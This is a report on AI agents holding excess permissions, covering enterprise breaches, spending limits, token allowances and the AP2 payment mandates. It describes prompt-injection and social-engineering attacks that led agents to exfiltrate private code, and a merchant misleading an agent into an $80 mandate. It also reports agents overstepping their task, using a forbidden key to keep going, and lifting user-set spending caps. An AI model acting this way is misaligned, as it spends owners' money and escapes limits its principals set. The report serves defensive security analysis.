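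| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Four of the six models still used a powerful tool in well over a third of scenarios, as the second column of results shows, although the first column suggests that the problem is almost solved. Labels without the instruction mostly changed the order in which models tried their tools. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, broke the original rule half as often, but its overall use of powerful tools fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%.

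Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished few tasks because it usually tried each tool with modest permissions once, then stopped and reported the errors. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but it may be quite a good outcome for a company that pays invoices, since a clerk can look up the supplier an hour later.

Changing the software around the model has also had disappointing results. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%. But the agent overstepped less often largely because it got less done. Among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

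Newer models may do better, but none of these three studies tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, which Anthropic had released by August 2026. Even a low rate adds up for an agent that works every day. Suppose the accounts-payable agent's supplier lookup fails temporarily on two invoices a day and the rates in the table apply to it, which nobody has tested. An agent based on GPT-5.2, with the instruction and labels, would then use a more powerful tool than it needed about once every 21 working days (1 ÷ (2 × 0.024)). With Qwen3.5-397B, this would happen about four times a week. In both cases the permission would come from the role that the administrator assigned in March.

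## What excess permissions lead to in enterprise systems

The "supplier administrator" role has let the wholesale company's accounts-payable agent change suppliers' bank details since March, and so far this has cost the company nothing. An excess permission does no harm until it is used. A thief could use it with a stolen credential, or the agent could use it by mistake or by following an instruction hidden in something it reads.

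The company has little control over how often keys leak from other firms' systems, misleading invoices arrive by email, or language models make mistakes. It has more control over the damage, because a thief or a misled agent can do only what the agent's effective permissions allow, which include anything it can do through the keys and tool servers it can reach.

### Stolen credentials

Microsoft (2024) describes how Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into Microsoft's corporate email. The group guessed the password of an old account in a test environment that didn't require multifactor authentication. It then took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It used that application to give its own applications a role that allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online,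 Microsoft's email service.

The excess permission was the test application's power over the corporate systems. Microsoft doesn't explain where it came from. SpecterOps' *Microsoft Breach* (2024), an analysis by an outside security company, infers that the application also had an identity in the corporate environment, which would have let the attackers use an existing configuration. Without that configuration, they would have controlled a test environment and needed another way into the company's mail.

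Microsoft advises customers to remove mailbox permissions that applications no longer need and to limit the rest to specific mailboxes. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough here, because the attackers created the mailbox access themselves. An administrator searching for applications that could read mail might have missed the test application, which was dangerous because it could grant that access to other applications. Microsoft's advice to look closely at any powerful identity that nobody recognises or uses fits this case better.

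Microsoft adds that its policy would require the second sign-in check if the same team set up the test environment today. As with GitHub's workflow tokens, the stricter rule had not been applied to existing setups.

Customers can also lose control of permissions they have given a supplier. Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company, and many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from these businesses between 8 and 18 August 2025. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

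The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), kept its customer support cases in Salesforce and warned that some could contain access tokens. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that the company searched the stolen data and found 104 tokens for its own services. Anyone with permission to read the support cases could have found and used these tokens. Cloudflare replaced all of them and saw no suspicious activity.

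Customers granted Drift its permissions when they connected it, much as the wholesale company accepted all eleven permissions that the warehouse connector requested. A sales chat tool needs contact details, but it probably doesn't need the full text of every support case. If Cloudflare had not given Drift access to that text, the attacker wouldn't have obtained the 104 tokens, though the contact details would still have been exposed. In a statement that Salesforce Ben quotes, Cloudflare accepted responsibility and said that third-party tools need to be "carefully scoped in what they can access".

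In the same theft, the attacker also obtained tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in Google Workspace. These tokens covered only accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. The attacker got into a very small number of accounts and, according to Larsen and colleagues, could not have opened any others at the same companies.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

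Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent will read. An attacker who can do this may not need to steal credentials, because the agent already has them.

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported an attack on an agent connected to GitHub's tool server. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, a malicious instruction in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attack relied on a token that covered every repository the user could access. A user creates such a token once and can then use it for any later task.

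A token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented the attack, because the agent could not have opened the private code or published it. But users would have to replace the narrow token as soon as a task required writing code, so they have a good reason to choose the broad one.

Rules about where an agent may send data can be too broad in the same way. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's incident-response and security-testing business. The testers persuaded an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They then gave it a token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code there.

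The company had approved GitHub as a destination, presumably because the assistant needed it for ordinary work. But the approval covered the whole site, including strangers' accounts. If it had covered only the company's own repositories, the transfer would have failed no matter what the testers told the assistant. The testers addressed the assistant directly, so the test doesn't show that text hidden in a document would also have worked.

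Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also describes a real intrusion at a software company, in which an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had tampered with. Once installed, the malware took the developer's GitHub tokens and spread through about 100 internal repositories, stealing source code and more secrets.

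Few developers need to change a hundred repositories for a single task. Google Cloud recommends giving an agent that reviews code only a short-lived token for the repository and branch under review, so that a hijacked agent can't alter other code. This limit would help only if the agent couldn't reach the developer's tokens. In the intrusion, those tokens were on the same machine as the assistant, and their permissions determined how far the damage could spread.

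### The agent's own errors

Harm can also occur without an attack. An agent may do more than the user asked, as in authorization drift, or fail to recognise that it should stop.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from the Mandiant report about an unnamed global financial-services company. The company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. The bill came to about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

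The agent could write to the company's billing databases as well as read them. Churchill argues that it only needed to read the ledger and, at most, propose corrections. The company had given it this access directly, so the excess came from the original grant rather than from gradual accumulation.

With read-only access, the agent couldn't have changed any billing records. It might still have disrupted the transactions, since thousands of requests can slow a database without altering it. The bill would probably have been much the same, because an agent can make paid calls without writing to the database. Preventing the bill required a limit on the number or cost of the calls. Permission to call a paid service doesn't usually limit the number of calls, so an agent that may make one call can also make 15,000, spending its owner's money without permission to make payments.

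Churchill also claims that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. That may be true of tests that only imitate attackers, but the company could have given the agent a few damaged records before launch and watched what it did.

In a smaller case, Improvado reports that its own agents spent $1,768 in one night with a key they had been instructed not to use. After running into an obstacle, they found the working key in their local environment and used it to continue. Nobody had decided to give the agents that key, but it was part of their effective permissions because they could reach it. The written instruction did not prevent the spending, but storing the key where the agents could not reach it would have.

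Docker describes a more serious incident, a thirteen-hour outage involving an agent with operator-level credentials in a live AWS environment. Docker's account is weaker evidence than Improvado's admission of its own mistake, because it is disputed and Docker sells software for isolating agents.

Owners often learn about such errors late. InfoQ (2026) explains that AWS's activity log records a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. In one case it discusses, a stolen cloud key led to a $14,000 bill, all of which could have built up before an automatic spending control took effect. At the financial company's rate of $50,000 an hour, a day's delay would have cost more than $1 million.

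### Permissions that are dangerous together

In the GitHub case, the agent read public discussions, opened private code and published changes, each an everyday action for a coding agent. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta".

This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of three things: access to private data worth stealing, exposure to untrusted content where an outsider can put the instruction, or a way to send the data out.

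Meta turned this idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data, and it can communicate externally or change something. The last property is broader than Willison's outward channel, which matters for the wholesale company because an agent that changes a supplier's bank details can cause a large loss without sending any data out.

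The accounts-payable agent already had all three properties at launch: it read emails from outsiders, could look up bank details, and could draft payments. Each of its permissions was necessary, so least privilege alone would not have satisfied the Rule of Two. The company relied instead on the comparison of bank details and the clerk's check as safeguards.

The role from March weakened both checks by letting the agent change the details on file. If a false invoice leads it to do so, the comparison will find a match, and the clerk will see a draft with nothing obviously wrong. The warehouse connector also lets the agent create a matching purchase order. These two permissions deserve attention well before the right to view holiday calendars, because they defeat checks the company depends on.

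Revoking a permission partway through a job doesn't necessarily separate the three properties again because, as Parkinson and colleagues note, information stays in the model's context after the agent loses the right to read its source. An agent that has read bank details can still disclose them after its permission expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat each property as lasting until the session ends and the context is gone. An agent that carries memories into its next session would need stricter treatment, since ending the session wouldn't remove what it had learned.

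The three properties can also be spread across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that examining permissions one at a time misses two kinds of power. An agent that cannot open sensitive data itself may be able to approve someone else's access to it. It may also be able to influence another agent that has the permissions it lacks.

Suppose the wholesale company adds a help-desk agent that reads support tickets and approves routine requests for access. The accounts-payable agent can open tickets but can't release payments. A false invoice could lead it to open a ticket to request permission to release them, and the help-desk agent might grant it. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately would find nothing alarming. The test application in the Microsoft breach was similarly dangerous because the attackers used it to grant access.

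In Parisel's model, one agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The model ignores links whose possible effects fall below a chosen threshold. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Parisel would have a company look for three situations:

- An agent can approve access for another agent that it also influences.
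- An agent can influence the agent that approves its access, as in the help-desk example.
- A chain of influence connects parts of the business that are supposed to stay separate.

To decide which links matter, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

**distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)**

Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0, and the multiplier runs from 1 to 2. The second factor is 1/2 if two resources share only the company, 1/8 if they share a division, and 1/32 if they share a department. The strength of a link is the largest distance between the relevant permissions of the two agents. In Parisel's worked example, the model keeps links of at least 0.21875 (1.75 × 1/8).

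This model finds agents that connect distant parts of a company, but it can miss fraud within one department. Two agents confined to the finance department in the example could score at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625, which is below the threshold. The model would draw no link between an agent that registers new suppliers and one that approves their payments, although accountants have long kept those two jobs apart. A lower threshold would catch the pair but would also produce many more links to examine. The model also assigns zero distance between reading a bank record and changing it, because both operations concern the same resource. Parisel leaves that difference to ordinary least privilege.

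The example is invented, and Parisel presents the model as a cautious way to find arrangements worth reviewing. A link means that influence is possible, though it may never occur. Even without the mathematics, a company could use the three situations as questions for an access review, which normally examines one account at a time.

### A survey that links access to incidents

These cases show how excess permissions cause harm, but not how often. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Permission Creep* cites a 2026 survey of 205 security chiefs and architects that seems to measure this. Of the organisations with over-privileged AI, 76% reported a security incident, about 4.5 times the 17% rate among those that enforced least privilege.

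The survey comes from Teleport, which sells access control and benefits from a large gap. tianpan.co doesn't give the size of either group, so 17% could mean ten organisations out of sixty or one out of six. If respondents counted any use of access an agent shouldn't have had as an incident, over-privileged organisations would report more incidents partly by definition.

A larger problem is that the same people reported both their organisation's access controls and its incidents. After an incident, a company investigates and often discovers its agents had too much access. A company that has had no incident may never have checked, and may sincerely believe it enforces least privilege. Some organisations with poor logs will have had incidents without noticing. These effects would widen the gap even if excess permissions caused no incidents at all.

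Another survey gives reason to doubt how well organisations judge their own controls. AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) summarises a September report on a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates of 202 technology and security executives at large companies. Of the executives, 94% were confident that their agents didn't exceed the permissions they needed, but only 32.7% had implemented least privilege, and 65% had seen agents act beyond their intended scope.

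If all the respondents answered all the questions, at least 59% were confident and had also seen an agent overstep (94 + 65 − 100). Both answers can be true, because an agent can exceed its intended task while staying within its permissions, or the overstepping may have happened before the company tightened its controls. AsiaAI.FYI used AI to translate and summarise a Taiwanese article, so the wording of the questions may differ from the original. Still, confidence was almost three times as common as the practice that would justify it. In the same survey, 46% couldn't fully trace what their agents had done in the past 30 days, so they would find it hard to count incidents accurately.

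In the EMA survey, agents had overstepped with a measurable effect at 29.2% of the companies, fewer than half of those that had seen any overstepping.

Teleport's two groups probably differ in other ways. A company with hundreds of agents has more opportunities for something to go wrong, and it may also find it harder to keep permissions narrow. In an invented example where permissions have no effect, companies with many agents have an 80% chance of an incident, and companies with few agents have a 10% chance.

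| Group | Share with many agents | Resulting incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged | 94% | 0.94 × 80% + 0.06 × 10% = 76% |
| Least privilege | 10% | 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 10% = 17% |

The number of agents alone could therefore produce exactly the published result, but any single factor of this kind would have to be at least 4.5 times as common in one group as in the other to explain the whole gap. Some differences between companies may be that large, but more likely several smaller differences and the reporting problems explain part of the gap, and excess permissions explain the rest. The survey reasonably supports the claim that over-privileged organisations have more incidents, but the ratio of 4.5 shouldn't be used to predict how many incidents a company would avoid by removing permissions.

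tianpan.co also cites a 2025 IBM report in which 97% of the organisations that had suffered a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls for AI. This says little without the corresponding figure for organisations that had no breach. If 97% of those lacked the controls too, the two groups would be identical in this respect.

A better study would count permissions from the systems' own settings, before anyone knew which companies would have an incident, and then follow the companies for a year or two. It would also need to cover ordinary software. Mandiant did not regard AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures". The forgotten test application at Microsoft was one such failure, and it involved no AI agent.

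## Spending authority on payment rails

Suppose a wholesale company has an accounts-payable agent that drafts payments and a clerk who releases each one. In February, the company lets the agent pay the packaging supplier's weekly invoices by itself.

A company can set a limit in money on an agent's permission to spend, unlike its permission to read a mailbox. The agent can make repeated payments, so a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. Whether the company can recover a mistaken payment depends on the payment rail, the system that carries the money, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but a bank can often do little about a transfer that has already reached a fraudster, and a blockchain usually has no operator to reverse a completed transfer.

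### The limits of a spending grant

The finance manager allows the agent to make up to four payments to the packaging supplier in February, each in US dollars and for no more than $1,000. At worst, the agent pays the supplier $4,000 that the company doesn't owe. The table shows what the agent could do if the manager left out one limit and kept the other four.

| Limit left out | What the agent could then do |
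|---|---|
| Payee | Send $4,000 to anyone, including the sender of a false invoice |
| Amount of each payment | Make four payments of any size, up to the balance of the account |
| Number of payments | Pay the supplier $1,000 again and again until the end of February |
| Time | Make any remaining payments years later, even after the company changes supplier |
| Asset | Pay 1,000 units of something worth far more than a dollar |

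The asset a limit is counted in matters most on payment rails that carry many kinds of money. If the account held ether, a cryptocurrency, at $3,000 a unit, a limit of "1,000" would allow payments of up to $3 million each.

A missing spending limit, like any other excess permission, causes no error. A payment system that allows unlimited spending when no limit is set violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

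In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment-control system from their company, ChainIT. The system records further limits, including the payment's purpose, the rail and whether the agent may pass on its authority. The agent acts alone within its limits, but a person has to approve a payment to a new payee or on an irreversible rail. Purpose is probably the hardest of these limits to enforce. Software can easily check the amount of a $900 invoice against a maximum, but not whether the boxes it bills for arrived.

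### Totals, periods and repeated payments

A limit that renews itself can authorise much more than it appears to. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, point out that an allowance of *p* a day over seven days authorises 7*p*. In general:

**total authorised = amount per period × number of periods that the grant touches**

An agent with a limit of $100 a day can spend up to $700 under a one-week grant. If the grant starts at noon and the limit resets at midnight, the week spans eight calendar days and the agent can spend $800. If the grant has no end date, total spending has no cap. Someone who approves "$100 a day" intending to allow a single $100 purchase has authorized several times that amount.

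Adding payees can also raise the total an agent can spend. The payments company Dakota explains in its documentation that each payee has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling. If each budget is $1,000, three suppliers can receive $3,000 in total, and adding a fourth raises the total to $4,000 without anyone changing a budget. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the grant of spending authority has a ceiling on the total amount or the number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

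Even a correct spending limit can fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose $1,000 remains in the agent's budget and two copies of the agent each request an $800 payment. If the payment system reads the balance for both requests before it records either payment, it approves $1,600. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving the money before authorising a payment, so the first request would leave only $200 for the second.

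Limiting the number of payments can prevent losses that a limit on the amount allows. For example, it would have stopped the ledger agent that ran up $50,000 in paid calls. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. A finance agent has four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but allows only one payment to be switched, and then decides to switch the 12-unit payment. An attacker controls the agent, and the payments fall due before the payment service can verify the payer's decision.

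If the service limits the total amount that may go to alternative recipients, the limit must be at least 12 to allow the correction the payer wants. But a limit of 12 also lets the attacker send all three of the 4-unit payments to alternative recipients. The attacker sends the other 12 units to the original recipient, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients.

If the service instead allows one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect only 16 units (the 12 and one of the 4s). No rule could do better without knowing the payer's decision, because the payer also approved correcting a single 4-unit payment in advance.

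Zheng and colleagues found a modest benefit in larger batches. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, with amounts adapted from simulated bank transactions, limiting the number of corrections reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17% compared with limiting the amount. The reduction was 10% to 13% with amounts from another source and under 3% in a further set of 760 cases. If all the payments are the same size, the two limits perform equally well. A company that waits until the service has verified the payer's decision avoids the loss altogether, so a day's delay may reduce losses more than a better limit would.

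### Unlimited token allowances

The best-measured default in payments concerns tokens on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Most of these tokens follow a standard called ERC-20. An application that exchanges or lends tokens has to be able to take them from a user's account, and the standard provides for this in three steps:

1. The user calls a function named *approve*, specifying a spender and an amount. The spender is usually the application's contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The token's records now show an allowance, but no tokens have moved.
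2. The spender calls *transferFrom*, specifying the user's account, a recipient and an amount.
3. The token's own contract checks the allowance and the balance, moves the tokens and reduces the allowance by that amount.

The spender chooses the recipient and can divide the amount into any number of transfers, and the allowance has no end date. An ordinary allowance therefore sets only two of the five limits in the accounts-payable example, the asset and the total amount, and an unlimited allowance sets only the asset.

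Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, examined every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and found 25.4 million approvals, of which 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. Unlimited approvals made up a higher share of actual grants, because the total includes approvals of zero, which users send to revoke an earlier allowance.

Unlimited approval saves money and effort because each approval is a separate transaction with its own fee. Someone who uses an application ten times sends twenty transactions if they approve the exact amount each time, but only eleven if they grant unlimited approval once.

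Users mostly didn't make this trade-off themselves. Wang and colleagues studied 22 well-known applications and nine wallets, the programs in which users confirm approval requests. All 22 applications requested unlimited approval. Only five of the 31 products let users change the amount, and only three explained what an approval does. The 60% therefore largely reflects what applications requested, much as the permissions of GitHub's workflow tokens mostly reflected GitHub's default.

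Wang and colleagues defined good practice as approving tokens only when needed and spending them promptly. They found that 2,475 of about 1.5 million patterns of user behaviour (0.2%) met this standard, and they take this as a sign that most users don't know the risk. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, since most of the products they examined didn't let users enter a smaller amount.

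How much the excess matters depends on how the theft happens:

- **A dishonest application.** In 2020 UniCat promised users a profit if they deposited tokens. Its operators then used a hidden function to take more than $140,000 worth, including tokens that users had never deposited. Approval of the exact deposit would have protected the rest.
- **An honest application with a flaw.** In 2021 a thief took control of part of Furucombo and stole more than $15 million in tokens that users had approved for it. Users who had approved only what they were about to spend would have had little or nothing exposed.
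- **A hijacked website.** Later that year attackers altered the site of an application called Badger so that it asked users to approve the attackers' own addresses, and $120 million was lost. A more modest default at Badger wouldn't have helped, because the attackers wrote the request.

The study's data are more than five years old, so the shares may have changed. An approval is also harmless while the account is empty, so the 60% doesn't measure how much money is at risk. Wang and colleagues calculated a risk score for three large tokens and rated 22% of users as high risk.

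A contract called Permit2 would complicate repeating the count. As You and colleagues describe it, users give Permit2 one standing approval, often unlimited, but it moves tokens only with a further signature or under a separate signed allowance. An unlimited approval for Permit2 is therefore much less dangerous by itself than one for an ordinary application, because the danger comes from what the user signs afterward.

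### A permit that outlasts its deadline

A permit is a signed message that creates an allowance. The user doesn't have to send a transaction, because someone else can submit the permit to the token's contract.

You et al. give the example of a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte. The agent may pay up to 25 USDC, a token worth one US dollar, by Friday. It asks the person's wallet to sign a permit that lists the shop's address, an amount of 25 USDC and a Friday deadline, so everything on the screen matches the request.

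The deadline, however, applies only to submitting the permit. Submitting it gives the shop an ordinary allowance, which never expires. Whoever controls the shop's key, including a thief who steals it a month later, can then send the 25 USDC to any address. In one test, You and colleagues submitted such a permit immediately and used it to move 285.09 USDC to an attacker's address 30 days after the buyer's authority had run out.

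They prove that a signed object can respect a buyer's limits only if it fixes who receives the money, caps the total and restricts the time of the transfer itself. Some common objects can't meet this standard however carefully the user fills them in:

| Signed object | Who can receive the money | Amount | Last possible transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approval | Anyone the spender chooses | As stated, or unlimited | None |
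| Permit | Anyone the spender chooses | As stated, or unlimited | None |
| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | As stated, or unlimited | Its expiry date |
| ERC-3009 authorization | The named recipient | As stated, once | Its expiry date |

An agent that has to pay one shop once should therefore use something like the ERC-3009 authorization, which the contract for USDC accepts.

To test whether existing checks catch the problem, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects, some correct and some with deliberate faults. They ran programs against copies of the relevant contracts to see which transfers each object allowed. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer outside the buyer's limits.

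| Check | Faulty objects accepted (of 1,680) |
|---|---|
| Simulate the intended payment | 840 |
| Compare payee, amount, asset and network with the request | 570 |
| Compare these and the expiry date | 295 |
| Allow only known addresses, with rules on amount and asset | 646 |
| Require an object to pass both of the two checks above | 265 |
| Closure, the researchers' own tool | 0 |

Simulation did badly partly because an allowance moves no money when it takes effect. The 265 objects in the second-to-last row include 90 permits and similar grants that do not specify the recipient. The rest had subtler faults. Another 90 became valid too early, 55 slightly exceeded a limit, and 30 were pairs of authorizations in which a retry allowed the same payment twice.

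Closure works out every transfer that a signed object could lead to and checks them against the buyer's limits. It accepted all 450 correct objects. The perfect score is weaker evidence because the same team wrote the tool and most of the tests. A separate program provides some support for the result. It tried its own sequences of operations and found violations in 49 of 56 faulty objects and none in the objects Closure had accepted.

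The researchers chose the faults themselves, so 265 out of 1,680 is not an estimate of how often such objects occur in practice. The coffee example follows from the rules of the token's contract and doesn't depend on these numbers.

Closure takes a few millionths of a second per decision, so speed is no obstacle. But it rejects any object that depends on a contract outside its trusted list, so a new payment service won't work until someone adds it. You et al. also want wallets to describe what a signature allows. For the coffee permit, they suggest "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

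### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Shops and card networks face a similar problem. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, writes that today's infrastructure assumes a person is present at checkout and offers little support for delegating authority to software. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to support this delegation and has donated it to the alliance. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for payments that an agent makes while the user is away.

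AP2 uses mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Both can be open, with limits for a future purchase, or closed, with the details of one particular purchase. Suppose the wholesale company lets a shopping agent reorder packing tape. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

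1. The agent drafts open mandates, and a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows them to the manager.
2. The manager approves, and the agent receives signed open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent chooses the tape, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and the price.
4. The agent completes and signs closed mandates for that checkout.
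5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the closed payment mandate against the limits in the open one. The merchant does the same for the checkout mandate.

If the manager is present, the agent can skip the open mandates, and the manager approves the closed ones directly.

A closed payment mandate must name the payee and the amount. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an open one limit the payees, the range of each amount, the total budget, the dates and how often the agent may pay, but all these limits are optional. If the agent may buy once a month, up to twelve times, for at most $100 each time, it can spend $1,200 unless the manager sets a lower total budget. If the manager sets neither a budget nor a maximum number of purchases, the total depends on when the mandate expires, and the expiry time is optional too. AP2 recommends the shortest period that allows the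 agent to finish its task, and a sample open mandate in the documentation lasts one hour.

The documentation could also confuse developers about units. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Confusing the two makes a limit a hundred times too large or too small. You et al. included this kind of mistake among their deliberate faults.

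A budget works only if somebody keeps a running total, since the signed mandate can't record later payments. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem before AP2 version 0.2, when the protocol didn't require anyone to reject a mandate that an agent had already used. In the paper's simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the repeated or redirected payments. One that also recorded each use and checked that the mandate matched the transaction stopped them all.

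AP2 version 0.2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent's cooperation, although AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. The companies that check mandates therefore need their own records of what the agent has spent, which AP2's budget rules call for.

### A $50 request and an $80 mandate

Signatures prove that nobody has altered a mandate, but the mandate may have been wrong from the start. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 and rates eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. Misleading information from a malicious merchant leads the agent to draft an open mandate that allows up to $80 and names no payee.

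The approval screen shows both terms with an explanation that makes them look routine, and the user accepts them. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid. The attack also relies on an earlier change that weakened the agent's check of the mandate against the user's request.

The mandate didn't name a payee. This made no difference to the $80 charge, because the merchant wanted the money for itself, but the agent could have paid somebody else under the same mandate. Although the maximum amount was too high, it still kept any single payment from exceeding $80.

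Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary software, outside the language model, compare the mandate with the user's stated limit. The approval screen would show the exact maximum and state that no payee is set, and it would not continue unless the user had explicitly agreed to leave the payee open. This is a good remedy because it makes the missing limit visible. It would also prevent any merchant's explanation from justifying a higher maximum.

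The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own. Their demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often real users would approve such a mandate.

An agent may also be able to change its own spending cap. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the models they tested lifted caps that users had set. A cap is safer in a system that the agent can't edit, such as the credential provider's.

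Even a correct mandate can lead to the wrong payment if the agent pays in tokens. The mandate specifies a merchant and an amount in dollars, but the wallet signs a blockchain address and a number of token units. You et al. found that AP2's sample code for token payments takes the address and amount from the payment requirements, which a merchant normally supplies. A merchant that puts a different address in those requirements could receive a valid signature for a payment the buyer never approved. You et al. therefore propose giving the wallet the buyer's limits in token units, along with the permitted addresses, so that it can check the payment against them before signing.

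### Cards, API keys and disputes

Card payments involve more parties that can refuse a payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a credential provider might obtain a token from the card network specifically for an agent's transactions, so that the agent can pay without access to the card number. The merchant can add a signal to the transaction to tell the card's issuing bank that an agent is involved. Any of the companies can also ask the cardholder to confirm the payment, for example in a banking app.

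These checks have no equivalent in an ERC-20 allowance, where the token's contract verifies only the allowance and the balance. They also require the user to step in, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. If a bank asked customers to confirm every agent payment, they would probably start approving payments without reading the requests, as Anthropic found among testers of its coding agent.

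Businesses often connect their software to a payment company through an API key. A restricted key permits only selected operations, such as creating payments but not issuing refunds. As with a token's scope, the wholesale company would still have to limit the payee, the amount and the number of payments elsewhere.

If an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the parties may disagree about who authorised it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the AI company's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All may be accurate, but none connects the charge with the task the user gave the agent.

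The user may have authorised the agent weeks earlier to use the account. That standing permission still covers checkout, and the retailer cannot know about today's instruction. A retailer that required an AP2 mandate for every agent purchase would have refused the order because the user never approved one, but a retailer that accepts the older kind of access token would not ask for a mandate.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Fortune reports that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records.

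AP2's mandates and receipts could supply some of that evidence. The documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer as parties that could be held accountable for a wrong payment, but the protocol leaves that decision to the payment networks. Better evidence won't always help the user. In the camera demonstration, the signed mandate would support the merchant, because the user had approved a maximum of $80.

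## Ways to keep permissions close to need

A spending mandate can limit the payee, the amount and the period because the buyer knows all three when signing it. For most other permissions, nobody knows exactly what the software will need. A company can instead remove unused permissions, let permissions expire, work them out for each task, charge the agent for holding them, or make a named person accountable for them.

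### Removing what the logs show as unused

Cloud providers offer tools that compare an identity's permissions with its activity. AWS added a search for unused access to its IAM Access Analyzer in November 2023. Such a tool typically works in four steps:

1. It records when each identity last used its permissions.
2. It lists the accounts, keys and permissions that nobody used during a set period.
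3. It drafts a smaller policy that leaves them out.
4. The owner checks the draft and applies it.

In October, the accounts-payable agent held 28 permissions and had used five in 90 days. The tool would draft a policy with only those five, which would remove the right to change suppliers' bank details. The finance manager can't interpret the role names, which is the main obstacle in an access review, but this wouldn't affect the tool.

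But the draft would also drop two exports that the agent has to prepare for the auditors in December, so two of the 23 removals would be wrong. A full year of logs would avoid both mistakes, but if the company waited that long, the agent could change bank details for another nine months. It makes more sense for the company to remove the dangerous permissions after 90 days, accept that it may have to restore one, and leave the harmless ones until it has a year of logs.

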